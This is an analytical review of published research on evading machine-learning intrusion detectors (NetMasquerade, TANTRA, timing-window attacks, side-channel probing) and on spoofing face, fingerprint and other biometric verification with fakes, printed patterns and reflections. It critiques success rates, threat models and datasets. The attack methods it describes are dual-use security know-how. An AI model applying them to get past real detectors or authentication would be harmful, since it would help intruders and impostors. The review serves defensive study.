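Liu and colleagues count 80 attack scenarios. This table covers 72 of them, 12 kinds of traffic for each detector, with an overall success rate of 96.65%. They report 99.1% for Kitsune in the text, but the overall figure is correct only if Kitsune's rate is 91.8%. The lowest success rate was 74.75%, for spam against the network using CICFlowMeter. NetMasquerade had the highest success rate in 56 of the 72 scenarios and never made more than ten changes to a flow. Amoeba splits or pads every packet, and the receiver must reassemble the pieces.

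The random attack made the same number of changes as NetMasquerade and still got about half of the flows past some detectors. Those detectors were therefore already fragile, and using learned rather than random changes roughly doubled the success rate.

Choosing the right place for a change mattered more than choosing the right value. In a test on two of the detectors with eight kinds of traffic, NetMasquerade's success rate averaged about 98%. It fell to about 43% when the program chose places at random, and to about 72% when the agent chose the places but filled in the flow's average values.

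The experiment also shows how much knowing a detector's features can help an attacker. Traffic Manipulator, an older attack built around Kitsune's features, evaded Kitsune 80.2% of the time but the other five detectors only 27% to 58% of the time.

### What the 96.65% depends on

NetMasquerade works only against a detector that sits in the traffic's path and blocks what it flags. Liu and colleagues consider this realistic because open-source detectors of this type drop suspicious packets by default. They also argue that operators hesitate to block a whole address because many legitimate users may share it. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that automatic blocking is common but doubt that an intruder can tell what caused a block.

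Liu and colleagues tested the method with some of the feedback made wrong. With 5% of the feedback wrong, the success rate fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points, and even with 30% wrong it declined without collapsing. The method can therefore still work when some attempts are blocked for reasons other than detection. It would not work against a detector that only alerts an analyst, because every attempt would get through and the agent would learn that the original attack needed no changes.

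The attack also depends on the detector ignoring payloads. NetMasquerade doesn't change them, so a system that inspects content has the same evidence as before. Inspection would probably help little against the web attacks in the experiment, which were encrypted, or against scans and floods, which contain little content worth inspecting. The botnet recordings were not encrypted, so a signature detector might have caught some of that traffic regardless of its timing. A signature detector would also make the feedback harder to interpret, because the attacker would not know which system had blocked an attempt.

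The last condition is that the defender tolerates repeated attempts. Against NetBeacon, the agent reached 35.6% of its final success rate after 200 attempts, 70.4% after 500 and 88.9% after 1,000. Training usually needed between 1,000 and 2,000 attempts. If Apruzzese and colleagues are right that an intruder may get only a few uncertain answers, the agent would learn very little.

Liu and colleagues reply that 2,000 attempts are few compared with the roughly 500 flows a second that one data-centre server handles, and that this volume is below the level at which common products report a scan. Their reply answers the concern about volume but not the one about alerts, because the detector has already classified every blocked attempt as hostile. If it blocks half of 1,000 attempts in an hour, an analyst may have 500 related alerts to look at.

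The two groups also assume different attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues' intruder relies on an infected computer inside the network, and an analyst can disconnect that computer. Liu and colleagues' attacker is outside the network and has a botnet, so an alert does less harm to the attack. Repeated attempts are therefore more plausible for someone flooding or scanning a network than for an intruder quietly copying files.

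Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training assumes a fixed decision boundary, so a defender could make the attack harder by retraining the model or varying it at random. However, a certified defence they tested did not stop the attack.

### Evading with no feedback at all

TANTRA, an attack from 2022, trains a neural network on a recording of the target network's ordinary traffic to learn the usual delays between packets. The attacker then sends hostile packets with similar delays. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* cites an average evasion rate of 99.99% for eight attacks against three anomaly detectors. TANTRA never queries the detector, but someone must first record traffic inside the target network.

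The Phantom State Attack, a timing attack on industrial networks described in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, needs no such recording. It moves packets across the boundaries of the time windows for which a detector calculates its statistics. In the experiment, the detector used the number of packets, the bytes, the duration, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets in each two-second window. The attacker could shift a packet by at most the standard deviation of its flow's gaps or an overall limit of between 0.1 and 1 second, whichever was smaller.

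The researchers tested 14 attack categories from two industrial traffic datasets, ToN-IoT and DataSense. The table shows some results at the one-second limit. Success is the share of previously detected windows that the detector no longer flagged.

| Attack traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed flood (ToN-IoT) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scanning (ToN-IoT) | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
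| Backdoor (ToN-IoT) | 22.5% | 23.5% | 17.0% |
| Ransomware (ToN-IoT) | 6.1% | 40.7% | 5.6% |
| Malware (DataSense) | 10.4% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| Distributed denial of service (DataSense) | 86.7% | 96.3% | 84.5% |

The 96.3% is not directly comparable to NetMasquerade's result because it counts emptied windows as successes. The DataSense attack exhausts a server by holding connections open and sends little traffic, so moving a few packets can leave a window empty, with no record for the detector to classify. The moved packets are then in the next window, where the detector may still flag them.

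An intruder is also less likely to escape detection than the success rate for single windows suggests. An attack that lasts a minute can fill 30 windows, and one alert may be enough to expose it. At a success rate of 40.7% per window, the chance of getting through even five windows undetected would be about 1% if the windows were independent.

Bigger timing shifts were more effective but easier to notice. When shifts were limited to 0.1 seconds, 83.6% of the altered backdoor traffic got past a set of four checks for suspicious timing, compared with 34.0% when the limit was one second.

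The researchers compared their attack with one that adjusted the features according to the detector's outputs. This query attack succeeded more often on the backdoor traffic, but it needed 29,120 queries in total. Across seven categories, the number ranged from 10 to 328,870. The comparison still favors the query attack, because that attack changed feature values instead of packets. In roughly 44% to 67% of its windows, the values were arithmetically inconsistent with each other.

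### Watching the detector work

Ennaji and colleagues tried using indirect signs of the detector's reaction instead of its output. Their program made small random changes to traffic and recorded the detector's response time, processor use, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. They used a statistical method to find when these measurements shifted abruptly, then ran further tests to find which traffic features best predicted the shifts. These were duration, total packets, packets per second and bytes per second. The attack then altered these features in small steps.

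The target was a single random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public data set. Its accuracy fell from 99.25% to 48%, and the share of attacks it detected fell from 97% to 44%. A separate anomaly detector caught only 16% of the altered traffic.

Ennaji and colleagues describe these conditions as strictly black-box, which is hard to accept. An outsider might notice delays and lost packets, but measuring the detector's processor and memory use normally requires access to its machine. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that few intruders could get that access. The detector's workload also may not reveal what it classifies as hostile. For example, a longer flow may take more memory to process whether or not its length affects the verdict.

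The fall in accuracy is also misleading because the experiment probably altered harmless traffic, most of which an intruder can't control. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, fell from 97% to 48%. Suppose the detector had raised 97 real alarms and 3 false ones, and the attack reduced the real alarms to 44. If harmless traffic had stayed the same, precision would still be 94%. The much larger fall means that the detector also began to flag many harmless flows. The drop in detected attacks is therefore the more relevant result, though it still depends on the measurements from inside the detector's machine.

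### What benchmark data can support

Public data sets let researchers compare attacks and detectors under the same conditions and show that a particular kind of evasion is possible. But they are a poor basis for estimating how often that evasion would succeed on a working network, and some are unreliable records of the traffic they contain.

KDD99 comes from a 1999 data-mining competition and contains simulated traffic from 1998, so it has none of the protocols or attacks invented since. NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of the same data, so it is just as out of date. Ennaji and colleagues list attack studies that used it as late as 2024, and Grini and colleagues' comparison of constrained attacks used it in 2025. Results on NSL-KDD can still show that an attack produces impossible records, but they provide little evidence about current detectors.

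CICIDS2017 is newer and covers 40 hours of activity over five days on a test network. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), users have reported duplicated features and packets, inconsistent timestamps, wrong labels and badly constructed flows. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) traces some of these errors to CICFlowMeter, a program with a timing flaw that made it end TCP connections incorrectly. If the program splits one connection in two, both records have the wrong duration and packet count. A detector trained on such records may learn patterns created by the software, and an attack may succeed by disrupting those patterns.

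Zaro started from a corrected version of the dataset and still had to remove 384,774 of about 2.1 million flows, because they were exact duplicates or had the same features as a flow with a different label. Duplicates make a detector look better than it is, since a flow in the test set may also be in the training set. Only 104 distinct web-attack flows remained, 32 of them for testing, so each test flow changed the measured detection rate by about three percentage points.

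Even after this cleaning, all four of Zaro's detectors caught at least 99.9% of ordinary attacks. Zaro calls these results "a ceiling, not an estimate of field performance", because the random split put nearly identical flows from the same attack in both training and test data. When Zaro trained three of the detectors on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic, one neural network's detection rate fell to 96.2%. The false alarm rate, which Zaro had set at 1%, rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%. On a network with a million harmless flows a day, that increase would add 4,000 to 6,000 false alarms a day.

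Researchers also use different versions of the same data. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that studies of CICIDS2017 reported different numbers of flows in each class, and that some left out whole classes. Success rates from different studies of CICIDS2017 may therefore not be comparable.

The botnet recordings used to test NetMasquerade contained almost no harmless traffic, so Liu and colleagues added some from the backbone archive on which they had trained Traffic-BERT. They used different months and consider the two sets unrelated, but both came from the same measuring point. The attacker may therefore have known more about the detector's harmless examples than the threat model implies. This does not explain the overall result, however, because the attack succeeded about as often on the other eight kinds of traffic (96.3%) as on the botnets (97.3%).

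Liu and colleagues replayed recorded attacks and did not test any detector in use on a real network. Replay can show whether a detector flags the altered packets, but not how a real server would respond to them. The server might give up on a connection after an unusual delay, or answer differently and change the rest of the flow. They also used special software to keep the spacing between packets accurate to the microsecond, but on the public internet, congestion would change some of those delays before the packets reached the detector.

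## Does combining face and fingerprint stop an impostor who has one fake?

A system that checks both a face and a fingerprint can still accept an impostor who has faked only one of them. In a 2014 simulation, impostors who showed their own faces but used a perfect copy of the victim's fingerprint got in about 70% of the time. Real fakes usually succeed less often, by an amount that depends on the fake, the matchers and the rule that combines their scores.

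Combining face and fingerprint may not stop an impostor who has faked only one of them. In *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010) tested a face and fingerprint system and found that the false acceptance rate rose dramatically when the impostor faked either trait. Designers have often assumed that an impostor must fake every trait the system checks, but a system with two sensors has more points to attack, and fooling one matcher may be enough.

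### How two scores become one decision

Most of these experiments use score fusion. Each matcher computes a matching score, a fusion rule combines the scores into one number, and the system accepts the user if that number reaches a threshold. The simplest rules add or multiply the scores.

Likelihood-ratio fusion instead compares how probable the two scores are for a rightful user and for an impostor:

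L = p(s₁, s₂ | rightful user) / p(s₁, s₂ | impostor)

Designers usually assume that the two scores are independent within each group. L is then the fingerprint's ratio multiplied by the face's ratio.

Suppose an impostor presents a good fake fingerprint and their own face. The fingerprint score is 100,000 times as likely to come from the rightful user as from an impostor. The face score is 100 times as likely to come from an impostor, so its ratio is 0.01. Multiplying the two ratios gives L = 1,000, so a system with a threshold of 1,000 lets the impostor in. That threshold is strict for ordinary impostors. Their average L is 1, so at most one in 1,000 can reach it.

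A fake face might be much less effective. If its ratio is 50 and the ratio for the impostor's own finger is 0.001, the product is only 0.05. An accurate matcher produces more extreme ratios than a weak one, so a fake that fools the accurate matcher can outweigh a low ratio from the weak one.

The rule accepts an excellent fingerprint with a poor face because rightful users sometimes stand in bad light, while ordinary impostors almost never get an excellent fingerprint score. This tolerance for one bad reading helps make fusion accurate. But the formula is based on impostors without fakes, so the rule is unreliable against an impostor who has one.

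### A perfect fake of one trait

Biggio and colleagues tested likelihood-ratio fusion in 2014 as the biometric example of their general evaluation method. They combined one face matcher with a fingerprint matcher for the left index finger, using a NIST collection of scores from 517 people. For each person, the collection has one genuine score and 516 impostor scores from each matcher. They estimated the score distributions from 80% of the data and tested on the rest.

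The simulated impostor knows nothing about the fusion rule and gets no feedback, but can fake one trait perfectly. The fake scores exactly as the victim's real trait would. The researchers could therefore simulate it without making one, by replacing the impostor's score for that trait with a rightful user's score and leaving the other score unchanged.

At a threshold where the genuine acceptance rate (GAR) was 0.90 and the false acceptance rate (FAR) was 0.001, the system accepted about 10% of impostors with a perfect fake face and about 70% of those with a perfect fake fingerprint. These spoof false acceptance rates (SFARs) are about 100 and 700 times the ordinary FAR.

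Biggio and colleagues conclude that the combined system is no more secure than either of its matchers, which understates the benefit of fusion in one respect. A single matcher with a GAR of 0.90 would accept a perfect fake 90% of the time, because it cannot distinguish the fake from the real trait. The table compares the three systems at that GAR.

| What the impostor has | Face check alone | Fingerprint check alone | Both combined |
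|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fake face | 90% | Ordinary FAR | about 10% |
| Perfect fake fingerprint | Ordinary FAR | 90% | about 70% |

Adding a fingerprint reader to a face login makes a fake face much less useful, but it also lets in many impostors with a fake finger who could not have passed the face check. Whether this improves security depends on which trait impostors can copy. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) also found that combined systems generally, but not always, resist fakes better than single matchers.

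### When only a few impostors have a fake

Most impostors may not bother to make a fake. The global FAR takes this into account by averaging over all impostor attempts. For one kind of fake it is

global FAR = (1 − π) × FAR + π × SFAR

where π is the share of impostor attempts that use the fake. If 1% of attempts use the perfect fingerprint from the 2014 experiment, the result is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.00799

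or about 0.008. This is eight times the ordinary FAR, and the 1% of attempts with a fake account for almost nine-tenths of the false acceptances. Even if only one attempt in 700 used the fake, those attempts would cause about as many false acceptances as all the others together.

A designer with a reasonable estimate of π can use the global FAR to compare systems, but it is a poor measure of the risk to one victim. If somebody already has a perfect copy of that person's fingerprint, the relevant figure is 70%.

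### Real fakes score lower

The perfect-fake assumption comes from *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, 2009). Researchers who use it don't have to make and test fakes, but Biggio and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that it may be too pessimistic.

In a 2016 paper, Biggio and colleagues compared it with scores from actual fakes. The fake fingerprints were made of silicone, alginate, gelatin or latex, always with the help of the finger's owner. The fake faces were wearable masks and photographs, either printed or shown on a laptop screen. The distribution of fake scores always lay between those of ordinary impostors and rightful users, but its position and shape varied a lot. Most fake fingerprints scored much like an ordinary impostor's finger, while a minority scored almost as well as the real one. Fake faces had a more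 even spread of intermediate scores.

They modelled a fake's score as a blend of a rightful user's score S_G and an ordinary impostor's score S_I:

S_F = aS_G + (1 − a)S_I

At a = 0 the fake is worthless, and at a = 1 it is perfect. For each attempt, the model draws a new value of a from a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Fumera, Marcialis and Roli (2011), in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, had already considered fakes of different strengths. An earlier version of the model used one fixed value of a for each kind of fake, but could not reproduce the few very high scores of fake fingerprints.

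The mean of a follows from the three average scores:

mean of a = (mean fake score − mean impostor score) / (mean genuine score − mean impostor score)

If rightful users score 0.8 on average, impostors 0.2 and fakes 0.44, the average fake gets 40% of the way from the average impostor's score to the average rightful user's, since (0.44 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4.

The standard deviation of a matters as much as the mean. Its square is

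(σ_F² − m²σ_G² − (1 − m)²σ_I²) / (σ_G² + σ_I² + d²)

where m is the mean of a, d is the gap between the genuine and impostor means, and the σ terms are the standard deviations of the three kinds of score. If these are 0.1 for rightful users, 0.1 for impostors and 0.18 for fakes, the standard deviation of a is about 0.27. Some fakes will then have a value of 0.8 or more. With average genuine and impostor scores, a fake with a = 0.8 scores 0.68 and passes a threshold of 0.65, although the average fake scores only 0.44.

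Biggio and colleagues grouped the fakes for each trait into three levels of impact, which they measured as the probability that a is above 0.5.

| Trait and impact | Mean of a | Standard deviation | Probability that a > 0.5 | Fakes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint, low | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.28% | Silicone (2009), alginate |
| Fingerprint, medium | 0.23 | 0.20 | 12.33% | Gelatin |
| Fingerprint, high | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35.67% | Silicone (2011), latex |
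| Face, low | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.01% | Photographs taken without the victim's help, masks |
| Face, medium | 0.78 | 0.19 | 89.83% | Printed photographs taken with the victim's help |
| Face, high | 0.91 | 0.11 | 98.75% | Another set of photographs taken with the victim's help |

These probabilities are not success rates, because a fake with a = 0.6 may fail against a strict threshold and one with a = 0.4 may pass a lenient one. The low-impact faces and high-impact fingerprints have almost the same mean, but their impact differs greatly because the face scores hardly vary.

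The same kind of fake had a similar effect on different sensors and matchers, so Biggio and colleagues suggest using these values to test other systems too. But silicone is in both the low and the high group, so material alone is a poor guide to how well a fake will work. Some groups were also small. The mask data, for example, came from only 17 people.

### Allowing for fakes that nobody has tested

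To simulate a fake fingerprint, the designer replaces the fingerprint score in each ordinary impostor attempt and keeps the face score. The blend formula computes the new fingerprint score from a random genuine score, a random impostor score and a random value of a. The designer then applies the fusion rule and counts how many attempts it accepts.

An attacker may have a better fake than any in the table. Biggio and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with many other means and standard deviations of a, which they call an uncertainty analysis. This gives a range of possible SFARs at each threshold instead of a single number. The range also shows which trait is the weak point. In their example, most fusion rules were more vulnerable to fake fingerprints because the fingerprint matcher was more accurate than the face matcher.

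They checked the ranges against two newer sets of fakes not used to build the model. The LivDet 2015 set has fake fingerprints made from several materials, and the CASIA set has fake faces presented as videos, bent photographs and photographs with holes cut for the eyes. The mean of a was 0.32 for the fingerprints and 0.33 for the faces, and the measured error rates almost always fell within the predicted ranges.

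This is a fairly easy test to pass. The simulated fakes run from nearly useless to nearly perfect, so almost any fake with intermediate scores would fall within the range. The test supports the assumption that fakes score between impostors and rightful users, but it does not show that the model can predict where in between a fake will score. The ranges also don't indicate which fakes are most likely, because the designer chooses which values of a to simulate.

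### Fusion rules that expect fakes

A secure fusion rule treats people with fakes as part of the impostor group. Suppose the designer expects half of all impostors to have no fake, a quarter to have a perfect fake fingerprint and a quarter to have a perfect fake face. If R₁ is the fingerprint's likelihood ratio and R₂ the face's, the new ratio is

L′ = R₁R₂ / (½ + ¼R₁ + ¼R₂)

When the fingerprint ratio is very large, L′ is roughly four times the face ratio. The impostor with ratios of 100,000 and 0.01 therefore gets about 0.04 instead of 1,000, while a rightful user with ratios of 100,000 and 50 gets about 200. A threshold of 10, for instance, separates the two. A flawless fingerprint can no longer make up for a bad face score, so the system also rejects a rightful user whose face image is very poor.

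In 2009, Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju proposed an extended likelihood ratio of this kind and a rule based on fuzzy logic. Both rules also accounted for the quality of each sample and how hard each trait was to fake. In experiments, they resisted fakes better than traditional fusion.

Biggio and colleagues replaced the perfect fakes in this approach with simulated high-impact fakes from their own model. They built two rules, a likelihood ratio and a support vector machine (SVM), and compared them with eight others on the LivDet 2015 and CASIA fakes. They created virtual users by pairing fingerprints and faces from different people, and allowed each system to reject at most 2% of rightful users. For the global FAR, they assumed that half of the impostors had no fake, a quarter had a fake fingerprint and a quarter had a fake face.

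The next table gives the average results for seven of the ten rules. The last column shows results for simulated high-impact fakes instead of the real ones.

| Fusion rule | FAR without fakes | SFAR, fake fingerprint | SFAR, fake face | Global FAR | Global FAR, simulated fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% | 9.6% | 17.8% |
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
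| Minimum | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% | 17.6% | 29.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% | 10.2% | 23.4% |
| Extended likelihood ratio (perfect fakes) | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% | 13.7% | 25.8% |
| New likelihood ratio | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% | 8.8% | 19.7% |
| New SVM | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% | 9.3% | 14.0% |

The rule designed for perfect fakes did worse against actual fakes than the ordinary likelihood ratio, which makes no allowance for fakes. Its global FAR was 13.7%, compared with 10.2% for the likelihood ratio. Each rule had to accept 98% of rightful users, so a rule that became stricter about one combination of scores had to become more lenient about others.

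Both new rules did better than the ordinary likelihood ratio, but multiplying the scores did best, with a global FAR of 7.1%. Multiplying penalises uneven scores. A pair of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same sum as two scores of 0.5, but its product is 0.09 instead of 0.25. Biggio and colleagues caution that this simple rule works well only for some distributions of scores, and expect trained rules to adapt to more of them.

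A designer relying on the simulation would have chosen the new SVM, which had the lowest simulated global FAR against high-impact fakes. Against the real fakes, it ranked third. It was still the best of the seven against fake fingerprints alone but the worst against fake faces. The differences between the top-ranked methods are also small compared with the variation between runs. The standard deviation of the global FAR was 4.8 percentage points for the product rule and 9.4 for the SVM.

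The minimum rule accepts a user only if both scores are above the threshold, so it comes closest to the intuition that an impostor must fake both traits. Yet it accepted 53.5% of impostors with a fake fingerprint. Because one low score is enough to reject a rightful user, the designer has to set a low threshold to keep these rejections down to 2%. An impostor's own face can then pass fairly often. A higher threshold would give more protection but reject more rightful users.

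A system can also check the traits one after the other. *Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric system under spoofing attacks* compared this serial design with combining all the traits at once, using real spoofing attacks. One fake was enough to threaten both designs, though the serial design could offer a better balance between accuracy and verification time.

### Four fingers and a face

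With more than two samples, a system can look for one that disagrees with the rest. In *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks*, Wild, Radu and colleagues (2016) tested a system that checked four fingers and a face. They created 85 virtual users and replaced one to five of the samples with real spoof samples.

They measured the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects rightful users. When they added the scores, the EER rose from 0% without fakes to 2.32% with one fake and 12.24% with five. These figures are not comparable with the 10% and 70% from 2014, because the EER threshold changes with each attack. A real system would keep its old threshold, so the rate at which it accepts fakes could be far higher than the EER.

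A single fake face raised the EER to 7.33%, but a single fake fingerprint raised it only to 1.19%. In the 2014 experiment the fake fingerprint was more dangerous, so which trait is weaker depends on the system. Here the faked finger was one of four, so the other three fingers and the face still counted against the impostor. Wild and colleagues also note that the face data were of poor quality.

Taking the median score instead of the sum made the system more resistant to fakes. If a fake scores 0.90 and the other four samples score 0.10, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15, the mean is 0.27 but the median is 0.12. With the median rule, one fake raised the EER from 0.42% to 0.87%, and two raised it to 1.20%. Without fakes, the median rule had a slightly higher error rate than the sum rule. The median rule can't help a system that checks one face and one finger, because the median of two scores is their mean.

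Wild and colleagues then developed a compromise that averages only the samples close to the median and also uses a liveness score, which estimates whether each sample comes from a real trait. The EER stayed between 0.47% and 1.81%, whether the impostor had no fakes or five. Rejecting anyone with a suspicious liveness score gave an EER of about 22%, because the errors of the five checks added up. If five independent checks each wrongly flagged 5% of real samples, they would together reject about 23% of rightful users.

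### Newer fakes and newer systems

The matchers and fakes in these experiments date from 2015 or earlier, so their error rates do not describe current products. Better matchers would not necessarily remove the problem, because a matcher that separates people more clearly gives a good fake a more extreme likelihood ratio. In Biggio and colleagues' tests, fooling the more accurate matcher usually did more damage.

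Fake fingerprints still work against some recent systems. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that tested three systems combining fingerprint matching with a liveness check. The systems accepted 0.22%, 16.5% and 50.7% of the fakes. The first was useless in practice because it also rejected 99.7% of genuine comparisons. The third accepted half of the fakes even though it rejected 18.8% of genuine comparisons. Many of these fakes were made from prints left on phone screens, whereas the 2016 model was based on fakes that all needed the owner's cooperation. None of the three systems checked faces, so the results show that the fingerprint half of a combined system can still fail, but not how often the whole system would.

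The 2025 conference paper *Evaluating a Bimodal User Verification Robustness Against Synthetic Data Attacks*, by Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, tests a system that combines the user's face with the movement of the phone as the user picks it up, rather than with a fingerprint. The simulated attacker has the phone, knows about both checks and uses synthetic data to imitate one trait or both. Data from a generative adversarial network, a type of model that learns to produce realistic examples, was a serious threat to the face check but much less so to the gesture check. A gesture that is hard to imitate helps only if the fusion rule gives it enough weight to reject an attacker whose fake face is convincing.

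Many systems also let users skip a trait, for example because of an injured hand. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Flexibility Has a Price*, measured how much this weakens security when nobody uses a fake. Their system could check any of seven combinations of face, iris and hand, each with its threshold set for an FAR of about 1%. The weakest combination accepted 1.21% of impostors, but 4.42% could get in through at least one of the seven, because different combinations tended to accept different people. On a second data set with only face and voice, the corresponding rise, from 1.68% to 2.52%, was too small to distinguish from chance.

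Some likelihood-ratio systems treat a missing trait as neutral, giving it a ratio of 1. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier finding that an impostor can exploit this by presenting only the traits that match well, which researchers call a modality selection attack. Their threat model excludes fakes, but the attack would be especially useful to an impostor who has one. The impostor with the fake fingerprint scored 1,000 after showing their own face, but would score 100,000 by leaving the face out.

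## How is a face, fingerprint or voice recogniser fooled?

An attacker can fool a recogniser with an input whose numerical description is close enough to the victim's, even if no person would confuse the two. In 2026, researchers fooled a commercial face recogniser this way more than nine times out of ten, at the strict threshold its maker recommends for police use. But they sent image files directly to the software and could see its matching scores. Attacks that had to pass through a camera were much less reliable.

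### How a recogniser compares two people

A face recogniser first finds the face in the image and aligns it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are always in about the same place. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a test in which alignment raised one system's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two-thirds of the errors. A neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, a vector that usually contains several hundred numbers. During training, the network learns to give similar embeddings to photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones to photographs of different people.

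The enrolled template T is one such vector, and the matching score measures how closely the vector x from a new image points in the same direction. If both vectors have length 1, this cosine similarity is

s(x, T) = x_1T_1 + x_2T_2 + … + x_dT_d

where d is the number of entries. It is 1 for identical vectors and 0 for vectors at right angles. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, estimated the threshold at which four open-source recognisers would accept one impostor in a million, and got values between 0.52 and 0.55. An accepted vector can therefore point more than 55 degrees away from the template. Strangers' faces rarely get that close by chance, but an attacker who searches for a match doesn't have to get very near the template to succeed.

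Speaker verification works similarly. The system described in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) extracts an embedding from each of two recordings and compares their similarity with a threshold. Many fingerprint matchers compare the positions of ridge endings, and iris recognisers often count the differing bits in two binary codes. These methods also produce a score that an attacker can try to raise.

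### From an image file to a real face

The best object z′ that an impostor can present is still the one with the highest score s(φ(z′), T), where φ now includes the neural network.

An attacker who can edit the image file can adjust every pixel slightly, in whichever direction raises the match score. The changes can be too small for a person to see, but changes that small depend on exact pixel values and may not work when printed and worn in front of a camera. A printer can't reproduce every colour, the camera adds noise and blur, and the pattern moves to different pixels and changes shape when the wearer's head turns.

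Researchers address this by simulating many capture conditions c and looking for the object that does best on average:

maximise the average of s(φ(c(z′)), T) over all simulated c

Suppose the threshold is 0.52 and the simulation has four combinations of pose and light. One pattern scores 0.80, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and another scores 0.60, 0.56, 0.55 and 0.53. A search that considered only the first combination would choose the first pattern, which fails in the other three. The second pattern has the higher average and passes in all four.

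The simulation has to include the changes that matter in practice. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes one method that models colour shifts, bending stickers and changes in lighting, and another that randomly moves, rotates and resizes the pattern. Even so, *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) reports that make-up attacks have been hard to transfer to the real world.

*CAAP* (2026) tested the approach on palmprints. The researchers optimised a patch under simulated capture conditions, printed it and photographed it with 10 people. They took 200 images for attacks meant to cause any wrong answer and 200 for attacks meant to cause a particular one. The paper reports high success for the first kind, but it counts a person as successfully attacked if at least one of 20 images fools the recogniser. If each image had only a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others, this measure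 would still give 88% success. The result is good evidence that the effect can survive printing, but it doesn't show how often a single attempt would work.

### Printed glasses

In the best-known early physical attack, presented in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed a coloured pattern on spectacle frames and left the rest of the wearer's face alone. Their follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), explains that the attacker could change only objects that the camera photographed, not the image itself. An ordinary printer also had to be able to produce the frames, so the optimisation included a penalty that grows as a pixel's colour gets further from the colours the printer can produce, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

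They tested the glasses on networks trained to recognise small groups. One group had five people from their laboratory and five celebrities. The other, according to Eye on AI's *Is That Guacamole Actually My Mother?*, had 140 celebrities and three of the researchers, with about 40 photographs of each person. Boing Boing (2016) reported a success rate of "up to 100%" and a cost of $0.22 a pair.

The "up to" figure is the best case, and the task differed from a login. These networks chose the most likely person from a list of 10 or 143, so an impersonator only had to make the target more likely than everyone else on the list. In verification, the wearer's match score has to exceed a fixed threshold, which the operator can raise. The experiment showed that a printed object could change a face recogniser's answer through a camera, but its success rate is weak evidence about current verification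 systems. The researchers later trained a generator network to design frames that did not depend on the wearer's face.

### The Ghost Attack

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, used a reflection instead of a printed object. The attack adapts Pepper's ghost, a 19th-century stage illusion in which an angled sheet of glass makes a reflected figure appear among the actors. Here the camera looks through the glass at one face and also sees the reflection of another. The captured image is

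captured = (1 − R) × original face + R × reflected face

where R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% in the experiment. If both faces are equally bright, the reflection is faint. In the strongest setting, the reflected face was ten times as bright as the original, so each contributed about half of the light.

The researchers tested 100 identities using 8,482 video frames, with no live participants. A laptop displayed the original face and a tablet supplied the reflection. They ran face matchers, liveness detectors and morph detectors on the results. A morph is a blend of two people's photographs that may match both of them, which could let them share a passport.

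The table shows the share of frames that each matcher accepted as someone other than the original person and the share it accepted as the person in the reflection. The thresholds correspond to false match rates (FMRs) of 5% and 1%.

| Matcher | Any other person, FMR 5% | Reflected person, FMR 5% | Any other person, FMR 1% | Reflected person, FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
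| AdaFace | 8.35% | 8.35% | 5.52% | 5.52% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 9.30% | 7.26% | 7.26% |
| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 6.07% | 2.84% | 2.84% |
| ArcFace | 32.75% | 6.73% | 13.67% | 0.00% |

The paper's headline figure is ArcFace's 32.75%, but most of those frames matched a third person who was in neither picture. Such a match only helps an intruder who would accept any account. No matcher accepted more than 9.3% of frames as the intended target. Even the stricter threshold allows 1 false match in 100, while NIST's limit is 1 in 10,000, so these rates would probably be lower on a system that met NIST's limit. MagFace resisted the attack best, but it also rejected 14.81% of genuine comparisons when there was no attack.

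An attacker may get to try many frames, which makes the attack more dangerous than the per-frame acceptance rate suggests. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, buffalo_l accepted 7.26% of frames, but 27% of the videos had at least one accepted frame. Whether one accepted frame is enough depends on how the login system combines frames.

The liveness results don't show that the reflection fools liveness detectors. At full attack strength, the three detectors classified between 79.5% and 94.5% of frames as live, but they classified about 90% to 95% of the laptop images as live without any reflection. A liveness detector ought to reject a face on a laptop screen, so these had failed before the attack began. Adding the reflection lowered the pass rate for two of them. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that a test with living people would lead to the same conclusions, but the experiment needs that test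 to show how the reflection affects liveness detection.

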